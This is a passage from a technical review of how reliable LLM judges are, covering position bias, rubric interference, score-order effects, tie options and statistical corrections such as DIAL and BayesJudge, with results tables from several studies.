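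| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

At 90%, the five ratings together hardly help to predict the verdict, so anyone who treats them as the reasons for it would be misled.

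Some of the unexplained variance may come from the judge following its instructions. It was told to choose weights to suit each question, but the regression assumes the same weights for all of them. A judge that weighted correctness heavily for a maths question and style heavily for a poem would therefore get a lower R².

The figures for DeepSeek-R1-32B also need caution because, in four of the five main settings, the program failed to extract 13% to 40% of the model's criterion ratings and recorded "no preference" instead. When the program misses only some of the ratings in a reply, this substitution weakens the link between the recorded ratings and the verdict.

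The judges in the table are also old now. In the MultiPref test above, all four reasoning judges gave verdicts that matched their own criterion scores every time, though they had an explicit rule for combining the scores.

Feuer and colleagues found a second problem, which they call factor collapse. In one setting, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, even though criteria such as completeness and conciseness should often conflict. The judges may have formed one general impression and repeated it for all five criteria, as human raters sometimes do.

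But the models in that setting ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can barely write a coherent paragraph will do badly on nearly every criterion, so some of the correlation must reflect real differences in quality. Using equally capable models, some terse and some thorough, would better test whether judges can tell the criteria apart.

Leaderboards don't show any of this. When Feuer and colleagues converted the judgments into the benchmark's final ranking scores, the same kind of regression explained 99.8% of the variation. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise in single verdicts.

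The mismatch between ratings and verdict is easy to fix by having a program compute the verdict from the judge's ratings with stated weights, instead of asking the judge for one. This still takes a single call. If the weights should depend on the question, they can be set before the judge sees any answers, as in Support Vector Rubrics. Feuer and colleagues didn't test whether computed verdicts agree with people better than the judge's own.

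Computing the verdict as a weighted average of the criterion scores does not reduce factor collapse, because if all five scores reflect the same overall impression, their average does too. Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate some of the criteria in separate runs. The raw scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

### Criteria that influence each other

If a judge rates several criteria in one reply, its verdict on one may depend on which others are in the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. Let M(c, R)[r] be the judge's verdict on criterion r when it reads conversation c with the list of criteria R. A judge without interference satisfies

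M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two lists R and R′ that contain r.

To test whether judges apply their criteria, the researchers kept the answer and the criterion the same and changed the list of criteria in four ways. They compared the criterion judged alone with the same criterion judged in the full list, compared a short list with a longer one, shuffled the list, and added criteria from unrelated conversations.

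In one case, Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. When it judged the criteria one at a time, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality, noting that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation. When it judged them together, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality, commenting that the answer contained no factual evidence.

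Judges often change their verdict on a criterion when they see it in a full list instead of alone. On HealthBench, with about 11 criteria per conversation, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria. All the verdicts stayed the same in only 36% of conversations, which is roughly what one would expect, since ten verdicts that each have an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same will all do so about 30% of the time. Random noise can't explain the changes, because repeated runs with the same list agreed at least 98% of the time.

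Longer lists of criteria caused more interference on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with graded criteria. On average, Qwen3-32B's score for a criterion differed by 0.20 points when it was scored in a list of two rather than alone, and by 0.36 points in a list of eight.

The proposed remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains the judge to treat each criterion in a list as if it were alone:

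1. The judge writes an evaluation of the whole list, and a program cuts it into one passage per criterion.
2. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads each passage with only that criterion in its prompt, and computes how likely each next word would be.
3. Training moves the judge's own word probabilities towards those of the copy, so that the other criteria have less influence on what it writes.
4. A second training signal preserves the format of the evaluation, because the model otherwise soon stops producing usable output.

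During training, the program also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones. No human labels are needed. The table shows how often verdicts on the full list matched verdicts on single criteria.

| Judge and dataset | Criteria matching, before | After | Answers with all criteria matching, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ResearchQA | 77.4% | 91.4% | 22% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, ResearchQA | 72.0% | 88.0% | 25% | 42% |
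| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 73.3% | 83.0% | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 81.9% | 87.4% | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, HealthBench | 88.7% | 88.1% | 36% | 36% |

SARA is based on the assumption that the verdict on a criterion is better when the criterion is judged alone, but the study's results cast some doubt on this. To check quality, the researchers compared the models' HealthBench verdicts with GPT-4.1's. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of criteria when it judged them one at a time and on 77.3% when it judged them together. Training made its joint verdicts more like its separate ones, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%. Agreement for joint verdicts rose from 72.6% to 75.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and barely changed for the two larger Qwen models. Because GPT-4.1 is also an LLM judge, these comparisons don't show whether SARA brings verdicts closer to people's.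 The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can provide useful context.

After training, the judge still needs only one call per answer, though the average length of Qwen3-8B's HealthBench evaluations grew from 405 to 611 tokens. The method requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial judges. It also works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because their reasoning mixes the criteria together and is hard to split into passages. With Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA, the share of answers with all criteria matching rose from 23% to 52% in the ordinary mode but only from 22% to 29% in the reasoning mode.

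### One criterion per call

A simpler way to prevent interference is to send each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared this with sending the whole rubric at once, using human labels from seven benchmarks. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are among their makers' cheaper models.

Switching between the two methods changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 22.6% of DeepSeek's and 11.6% of Gemini's. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since rerunning the same whole-rubric requests on a tenth of the items changed 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts, respectively. The two methods were also run eight days apart, so the companies could have updated their models in between. Even so, the method of asking clearly affected individual verdicts.

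It had much less effect on accuracy. Three judges and nine datasets gave 27 comparisons. The two methods were within 5 points of each other in 16, the data were inconclusive in 7, and the difference was significant in 4. Two of those four favoured one criterion per call, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies.

The other two differences, both on essays by English learners, favoured the whole rubric, and they were the only ones that clearly remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Luna's accuracy rose from 14.1% to about 20% and Gemini's from 29.8% to about 36%. Both judges marked the essays too harshly, and seeing all the criteria together made them slightly more lenient. They were still far less accurate than human raters, who matched the average of their colleagues 51.4% of the time.

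Interference therefore makes individual verdicts unstable, but separate calls don't reliably make them more accurate. Items averaged about five criteria, so separate calls meant about five times as many requests. The cost rose less, to about 1.8 times the whole-rubric cost for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times for DeepSeek. That increase is modest for someone who needs verdicts that don't change when a criterion is added to the rubric. Separate calls don't prevent a judge from misunderstanding a criterion or, as with the essays, applying it too strictly.

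### The order of the score options

When a judge scores a single answer on a single criterion, the rubric often describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge picks the description that fits best. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this is a multiple-choice question, and that even here a judge may favour an option because of its position in the list.

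A judge's preference for a position in the list of scores is hard to detect when the scores always appear in the usual order, from 1 to 5. A judge that often gives a 5 may be generous, may favor the last option, or may be rating excellent answers. Xu and colleagues therefore showed each item with the scores in ten orders. Five are rotations of the normal list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five are rotations of the reversed list. Each score appears twice in each position, so a judge that ignores the order should choose each position 20% of the time.

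One study tested six open-weight models as judges of stories, news summaries and chatbot answers. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the first option 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no single order of options suits every judge.

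Xu and colleagues separate the possible causes with a model of the judge's choice. The appeal of score ℓ for item i, when its description is in place s, is

u = γ_iℓ + β_ℓ + α_s.

Here γ_iℓ is how well the description fits the answer, β_ℓ is the judge's overall tendency to choose that score, and α_s is its tendency to choose whichever option is in that place. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^u. Because the balanced orders put every score in every place, it is possible to distinguish a judge that favors high scores (high β for 5) from one that favors the end of the list (high α for the last place). The standard deviation of α across the five places ranged from 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. If α is 0.72 higher in one place than in another, an option's probability of being chosen there is about twice as high, relative to that of the other options.

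Averaging the scores from all ten orders cancels this preference. Xu and colleagues compared the result with the average of ten runs in the normal order, to make sure that any gain didn't just come from more calls. They tested six judges on two datasets with human ratings. Averaging across orders significantly improved the correlation with the human ratings in 8 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 0.083, and never significantly reduced it. Strongly biased judges tended to gain the most.

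Ten calls per score is expensive, but fewer calls can achieve most of the gain. Three different orders achieved 70% of it and five achieved 87%, while ten runs in the same order achieved only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as exactly balanced ones.

Changing the prompt was less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options barely changed its position preference, and describing the options in prose instead of a list made the preference about a fifth stronger. Showing the judge two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third.

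Xu and colleagues also found that when a judge scores several criteria at once, their order affects the scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale, an effect similar to that of shuffling in the interference study. Averaging over several orders of the criteria improved the correlation with human scores in 6 of 12 comparisons. Scoring one criterion per call avoids this problem, but doing so with three orders of the score options takes 15 calls to grade one answer on five criteria.

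The order of the options can also decide which answer wins. Xu and colleagues found that, for questions with four candidate answers, the normal order and the balanced average produced different winners on 15% to 41% of questions. Position bias may not be the only reason, because GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of questions. With whole-number scores, several answers can easily tie for first place, and averaging ten scores breaks those ties by small margins that may mean little. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether people would prefer the new winners. Averaging over orders also leaves the judge's other biases in place.

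## Experiments that repeat a comparison with the order or wording changed

Averaging over orders takes only two calls when a judge compares two answers. The judge compares A with B, then compares them again with their positions swapped, and a program maps both verdicts back to the original answers. If both verdicts favor the same answer, that answer wins. If they conflict, the program records a tie or, when the judge also gives scores or probabilities, averages the two results.

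### The arithmetic of a swap

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0 means 50% and positive values mean more than 50%. In a simple model, the log-odds that a judge picks A are

q + b when A comes first, and q − b when A comes second.

Here q is the judge's preference for A apart from order, and b is its bias towards the answer shown first. If q = 0.5 and b = 1, the log-odds of picking A are q + b = 1.5 when A comes first and q − b = −0.5 when it comes second. The judge therefore picks A 82% of the time in the first order and 38% in the second. Averaging the two log-odds cancels b and leaves q = 0.5, which corresponds to picking A 62% of the time.

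Averaging the probabilities gives a slightly different answer, 60%, and the gap grows with the bias. If b were 3, the judge would pick A 97% and 8% of the time, and the average would be 52%, although q would still correspond to 62%. Averaging probabilities therefore makes a strongly biased judge appear to have almost no preference between the answers.

Keeping only the verdicts that agree also removes b. The odds of two verdicts for A rather than two for B are e^(q+b) × e^(q−b) = e^(2q), which doesn't contain b. In the example, A wins 73% of the pairs on which the verdicts agree. But the verdicts conflict on 58% of pairs, which end as ties. With b = 3, about 90% of pairs would end as ties.

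All of this assumes that coming first helps A and B equally. Suppose instead that A is shorter and that short answers benefit more from coming first, so the order adds 1.5 to the log-odds of picking A when A is first and subtracts 0.5 when B is first. If the true preference for A is q = 0.5, the log-odds are 2 and 0, and their average is 1, twice the true preference. Swapping the order can't reveal this error, because a judge with a true preference of q = 1 and a constant position bias of b = 1 would produce the same two numbers.

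A tie is the right result for nearly equal answers, but a method that always names a winner will pick one anyway. If q is 0 and b is 1, the two verdicts conflict 61% of the time, and when they agree, the winner is random.

### Flip rates when the judge must pick a winner

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had closely matched pairs of summaries judged in both orders. Four open-weight models each summarized 200 recent science articles from the Guardian, which gave 1,200 pairs. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of comparisons. The researchers then had the models revise each summary towards a tenth of its article's length, and the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%.

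Four judges compared every pair of revised summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. The prompt showed the article either before or after the summaries. In the table, the net lean is the first column minus the second, in percentage points.

| Judge and place of the article | Picked first place twice | Picked second place twice | Flip rate | Net lean to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
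| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | +51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | −18.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | +3.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | −31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | −25.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | +13.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | −1.0 |

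In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. The pull b therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt, so a correction estimated with one layout could increase the bias with the other.

The last row shows that a judge can flip often and still have almost no overall preference for either position. gpt-oss-120b picked the first position on 49.5% of all its calls, but its verdicts conflicted on nearly a quarter of the pairs. The flips towards the first position and those towards the second cancelled out, so counting only first-position wins would miss the bias.

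Such flips can come from random variation, or from an order effect that favours the first summary on some pairs and the second on others. Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts for 50 of the articles, which helps to separate the two. Between two identical forced-choice runs, gpt-oss-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts. Swapping the summaries would produce flips at about that rate even if order had no effect, so random variation could explain more than half of its flips. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts between identical runs but flipped on 46% of pairs after a swap, so nearly all of its flips came from the order.

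Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. The pairs whose verdicts flipped were hardly more similar in wording or meaning than the others, but almost all the pairs were close paraphrases, so there was little variation in similarity to compare. The study used no human labels, so it can't show which pairs were equal in quality.

Its results also bear on situational preference, Feng and colleagues' explanation for inconsistent judges. For each article, it examined groups of three summaries and kept only those in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these groups contained a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The remaining groups were probably the easiest, since between 54% and 85% of all groups dropped out. But if judges often changed their criteria from one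 pair to the next, one would expect more circles among them.

### Allowing an "equal" verdict

Letting a judge call a tie, which might keep it from falling back on position to pick a winner, mostly didn't help on its own. When Zarei and colleagues added the option to answer "Equal", disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight settings. They counted any change between the orders as a disagreement, including a change from a win to a tie, as SAGE does.

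With the article first, GPT-5-mini's outright reversals fell from 27.1% of pairs to 12.8% when it could declare a tie, but on another 26.4% it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet its flip rate with the article first rose from 53% to 70% when the option was added. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini switched from favoring the second summary to favoring the first. It picked the first summary 37.2% of the time without the tie option and 59.5% with it, although it declared a tie on only 0.5% of calls.

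The tie option worked better with a written analysis. The judge first described each summary separately on four criteria (consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency) without naming a winner. It then saw the same two descriptions in both orders and compared the summaries on each criterion, with ties allowed. Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge compared the summaries on each criterion without the descriptions or the tie option.

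That baseline was poor, because a judge forced to say which of two fluent summaries is more fluent is likely to pick by position. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent answers on up to 82.2% of those comparisons. The full procedure still did better than a single overall forced choice in seven of the eight settings. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, where the rate of inconsistent answers was 36.0% with the full procedure and 28.0% with the single choice.

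Most of the new consistency came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Some ties replaced choices that had already been consistent. With descriptions and the article first, gpt-oss-120b picked the same winner in both orders on 59% of comparisons without a tie option and 25% with one. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it still picked different winners 42% to 51% of the time.

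The remaining disagreement was mostly about informativeness (a median of 42.7%, compared with 4.0% for fluency). Two summaries of the same length can leave out different facts, and the judge has to decide which facts matter more.

These results support one possible explanation for SAGE's rubric result, which is that thinking about criteria beforehand leads a judge to declare more ties. When judges could declare a tie, adding the descriptions raised the share of ties and lowered disagreement in all eight settings. GPT-4o-mini's share of ties rose from 29.8% to 68.3% when the article came last. A description of one summary differs from a rubric written from the question alone, but they are similar enough that there is good reason to report ties alongside any gain in consistency.

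### Estimating the order effect from many comparisons

Most judges return a verdict rather than a probability, and two verdicts on one pair say little about q or b. With many comparisons, a statistical model can estimate both. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this for leaderboards. Each chatbot i has a score s_ki from judge k, and the log-odds that the judge prefers chatbot i to chatbot j are

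s_ki − s_kj + b_k if i's answer comes first, and s_ki − s_kj − b_k if it comes second.

This is the earlier model with q written as a difference between two scores. It doesn't require a swap for every pair. If a judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A, adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves 3b. But a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would produce the same verdicts, and b would then reflect circular preferences rather than position bias. Showing each pair in both orders would distinguish the two cases.

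DIAL estimates the order effect and the match with human preferences in separate steps. It first removes each judge's order effect, b, then extracts consensus scores from all the judges and calibrates them with a small number of human comparisons. In the simplest version, the human scores are a multiple of the consensus scores. The human data therefore determine only the size of the differences between scores, and the ranking still comes from the judges unless the multiple is negative.

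An adaptive version uses the human comparisons to adjust the consensus itself. It sets the weight given to the LLM judgments by estimating how well each possible weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks with human preferences. When they simulated a leaderboard that swaps the order of only 5% of its pairs, a method that ignored order became much less accurate at predicting human choices, while DIAL stayed stable. A leaderboard that judges every pair in both orders should have less need for a correction for order.

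Human calibration helped most when labels were scarce. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 chatbots, a ranking from human comparisons alone needed about 800 of them to reliably produce finite scores. DIAL ranked the chatbots well with fewer. With only 2,000 LLM judgments, the adaptive version improved as human labels accumulated, but the simple version hardly did, because the labels couldn't correct its ranking.

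Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, add ties and the habits of individual human raters. For one comparison, the model gives A, a tie and B probabilities proportional to

e^(θ+β), e^τ and e^(−θ−β)

when A comes first, and reverses the sign of β when A comes second. Here θ is the preference for A, τ the tendency towards a tie and β the judge's position bias. The log-odds of A against B are 2θ ± 2β, so the earlier q equals 2θ and b equals 2β.

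Tie labels are necessary because forced choices hide how often the judge would rate two responses as equal. If a judge picks A in 60% of forced choices, it might do the same when ties are allowed, or it might label half the pairs as ties and pick A on 30% and B on 20%.

The estimates for three judges of news summaries differ widely. The last column is calculated from β for two equally good summaries.

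| Judge | Estimated β | b, the shift in log-odds | Chance of picking the first, if no tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1% |

The raw verdicts show the same pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on one pair. Averaging the two verdicts from such a judge gives mostly ties.

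Both models use a single order effect for each judge, regardless of content. In Zarei and colleagues' results, this effect changes with the layout and even when a tie option is added, so the estimates in the table apply only to the prompt used to obtain them.

An LLM judge's verdicts can still reflect one group's preferences more than another's after position bias is removed. When Zhang and colleagues combined the LLM's corrected verdicts with ratings from experts and crowdworkers, the LLM's verdicts moved the estimates towards the experts' standard. Their model predicted a left-out expert's choices 65.3% of the time, up from 43.7% with human ratings alone, while its accuracy for crowdworkers fell from 68.9% to 42.3%.

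### Using the judge's probabilities

A verdict doesn't show how strongly the judge preferred the winner. In the opening example, the judge picks A with 82% probability in one order and 38% in the other. If a program takes the more likely verdict in each order, it gets A and then B, and records a tie. If it averages the probabilities instead, it gets 60% for A and picks A.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared choosing a verdict in each order and then combining the two verdicts with averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing. Language models compute a probability for every possible next word, and some providers make those probabilities available. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. A tie counted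 as half right, so part of the gain came from breaking ties correctly. When the order reversed its verdict, this judge evidently tended to assign a higher probability to the verdict that favoured the better answer.

Breaking every tie also made the judge overconfident. On RewardBench, the squared error of its predictions rose from 0.240 to 0.265 when the program averaged the judge's preferences and named a winner. Reporting the averaged preference instead of a winner gave an error of 0.222 and about the same accuracy.

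GPT-4o gained much less. In a similar comparison on RewardBench, its accuracy rose with averaging first from 88.4% to 88.6% when it explained its verdicts and from 89.7% to 90.5% when it didn't. GPT-4o rarely contradicts itself, so there were few conflicts for averaging to resolve.

The same idea works when the judge scores each answer separately. If the most likely score for both answers is 8, the result is a tie, even if 9 was almost as likely for one of them. The mean of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, preserves that difference. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the better answer had the higher mean in 69% of those. Across four judges and several formats, the mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

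Asking the judge to explain itself first reduces the benefit of averaging. Once it has argued for one answer, it assigns nearly all the probability to one verdict, which leaves little information about its uncertainty. When the mean was used, judges that gave scores did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Small judges that chose between two answers often did better with an explanation, so Wang and colleagues recommend that small judges score answers separately. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and today's reasoning models, which think at length before every verdict, may leave even less to average.

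### Rewording and repeating the prompt

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two other irrelevant changes, repetition and wording, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. Each judge gave 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs of good answers, and on average 13.6% of them went against that judge's majority verdict for the pair. The paper calls this the flip rate, which is different from the rate of conflicts after a swap described above.

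The variation was concentrated in about half of the questions, where 23.6% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 2.9% on the rest. At a temperature of zero, which minimizes the randomness of a model's output, the overall rate of verdicts against the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the normal temperature, it took 11 verdicts for the majority to match the 50-verdict majority 95% of the time.

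For the wording test, each judge evaluated ten of the pairs 20 times with each of two prompts. One began by calling the judge "impartial", and the other asked it to be "fair and unbiased". The majority verdict changed in 2 of 10 cases for GPT-4o-mini and 3 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. Chance alone would probably have changed about one of the 20 cases, judging by how closely 20 verdicts matched the full 50. With so few cases, the true rate of change for the two judges combined could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the two differed in more than wording.

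The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, the opposite of its preference in the BayesJudge study. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers labelled A, so self-preference could explain this result.

Zarei and colleagues' data provide a larger test, because their two overall-preference prompts differed only in the tie option. When a judge named a winner under both prompts, the winner changed in 10% to 24% of comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, the winner changed in 24.4% of comparisons, against at most 2.6% between identical runs, so the prompt clearly mattered. For the two judges that reason before answering, most of the changes could have been noise.

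### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

These results may be compatible with SAGE, whose aggregate scores hardly changed when Feng and colleagues reworded the prompt. SAGE's IPI counts how often a judge contradicts itself when the answers are swapped, but doesn't record which answer it prefers. If a judge picks answer A in both orders under one prompt and answer B in both orders under another, its IPI is zero for both prompts, even though the rewording reversed every verdict.

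Averaging also hides changes in individual judgments. A judge that flips on 30 of 100 pairs with one prompt and on 30 partly different pairs with another has an IPI of 0.30 both times. Zarei and colleagues found that this happens even with identical prompts. With ties allowed, GPT-5-mini changed about 11% of its winners from run to run, but its overall disagreement between orders stayed between 57.3% and 58.7%.

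Stable aggregate scores are therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't affect individual verdicts. Wording can also change the aggregate scores. Adding a tie option raised DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate by about 17 points, and telling SAGE's judges not to explain their verdicts changed their scores considerably.

### Flagging single verdicts that may be wrong

Repeated judgments can also show which verdicts to check by hand. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had five judges compare each pair of answers in both orders under three rubrics, for six conditions in total. Under the standard rubric, the judge was to choose the better or correct answer. Under the strict one, any material error was supposed to make an answer lose, and under the third, the judge was to check the facts and instructions before choosing. The rubrics differ slightly in what they require, so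 a change of verdict between them isn't always a mistake.

Their model extends the log-odds of the swap. For pair i, judge j and condition c, the log-odds of preferring A are

a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise,

where q_i is the panel's shared preference, a_j how strongly the judge responds to it, and b_j its general lean towards A. A change in order or rubric shifts all judges by δ_c and judge j by a further κ_jc. From this model, a program derives three warning signs: the panel's preference is close to even, a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers predict, or a change of condition would shift the probabilities a lot. It converts each sign into a percentile z and combines them as

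risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

The calculation uses no correct labels. Ba and colleagues used them only to check whether high-risk verdicts were wrong more often. On Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict of 17 judges disagreed with the human label on 34.3% of pairs. In the lowest-risk half of pairs, it disagreed on 19.5%, compared with 22.2% for the best simpler method. Across five benchmarks, the average error in the lowest-risk half was 14.7%, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler method overall.

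The method can also give a high risk score to a unanimous verdict. On one Chatbot Arena pair, every judge preferred A, so a vote count would have given the verdict full confidence, but the human label was B. The risk score was 0.967, mainly because the pair was extremely sensitive to a change of order.

The study doesn't report the effect of rewording separately, so how much it contributed is unclear. The study varied the rubric on only two of the five benchmarks, and these had just 83 and 40 test pairs per trial. On the larger, LLMBar, the error in the safer half was 23.8%, against 26.5% for the best simpler method, a difference of about one pair per trial. The model also assumes that a given change of order or rubric shifts a judge's log-odds by the same amount on every pair. It will therefore tend to flag close calls, and may miss a pair where the wording matters for a reason specific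 to that pair.

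## Experiments that change which answers are judged together

Some experiments show the judge an answer alone, paired with a new alternative, or in a longer list, whereas swapping two answers or rewording the request keeps the same pair. Judging every answer alone removes the influence of other answers, but also removes comparisons that usually help the judge.

### Why comparison can favour surface features

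In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) illustrate the risk with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two engineers may pick the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills, because fluency is easy to compare. They suggest that an LLM judge similarly favors length or a confident tone when it compares two answers side by side.

Jeong and colleagues tested this on LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. In one pair, the instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer lists many applications, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner. People preferred the vacuum cleaner answer because the instruction asked for a single example, but GPT-3.5 picked the list for its breadth. For ordinary answers, the researchers used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench.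 The table shows accuracy.

| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, separate | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

On the adversarial pairs, every judge was more accurate when it scored the answers separately than when it compared them. GPT-3.5 did worse than guessing when it compared the answers, so the misleading features evidently biased it toward the wrong ones. Separate scoring improved accuracy by 16 points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 for GPT-4o, and the gain may be small for today's stronger models too.

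Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but picked that answer anyway.

Tripathi and colleagues found a larger difference between the formats. They took pairs from MT-Bench, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had four open-weight judges evaluate the pairs again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. Some of these reversals may have been correct, since the rewriting model could have improved the answers in other ways.

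### What separate scoring loses

On the ordinary pairs in the table, pairwise comparison is instead 5 to 17 points more accurate than separate scoring. Llama-3.1-8B, which the table omits, did better with separate scoring on both sets.

A judge that sees one answer at a time has no reference point for its scores, so they often tie. Tripathi and colleagues tested pairs of answers that differed only in features such as tone. Judges gave identical scores to 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring each answer separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Ties were correct for these pairs, but they are a drawback when one answer is slightly better.

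Ties don't fully explain the advantage of comparison, however. Jeong and colleagues repeated the test on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, where every pair has a winner. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which breaks most ties. Pairwise comparison was still more accurate, by 12 points for GPT-3.5 and about 4 for GPT-4o.

Feng and colleagues measured how often the two formats agree on SAGE's questions. They had each judge score every answer twice and checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison.

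| Judge | Agreement, easy set | Agreement, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.777 | 0.415 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.685 | 0.325 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.615 | 0.403 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 | 0.202 |

GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement of the thirteen judges on both sets. Feng and colleagues blame the low figures on a poorly calibrated internal scale. Ties probably explain much of the low agreement, since six answers from the same model could easily all get a 9, but the paper doesn't report how often scores tied. If both formats always named a winner, even unrelated verdicts would agree about half the time, and every judge was below that on the hard set.

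High agreement between formats doesn't make a judge reliable either. On the hard set, Llama-3.1-8B had higher agreement than Gemini-2.5-Pro, but its verdicts changed more than twice as often when the answers swapped places.

### Analysing each answer before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues propose a hybrid called PREPAIR. The judge first writes a short analysis of each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other. In a final call, it reads both answers and both analyses and picks a winner.

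Across six judges, average accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 59.5% to 70.6%. The paper reports this as a 24.48% improvement, which is the average of the judges' relative gains. Most of the gain came from weaker judges. GPT-3.5 gained 18 points, GPT-4 gained 3 and GPT-4o gained 0.3. Plain separate scoring was still slightly better for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the ordinary pairs, PREPAIR hardly changed accuracy for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and lowered it by about 3 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

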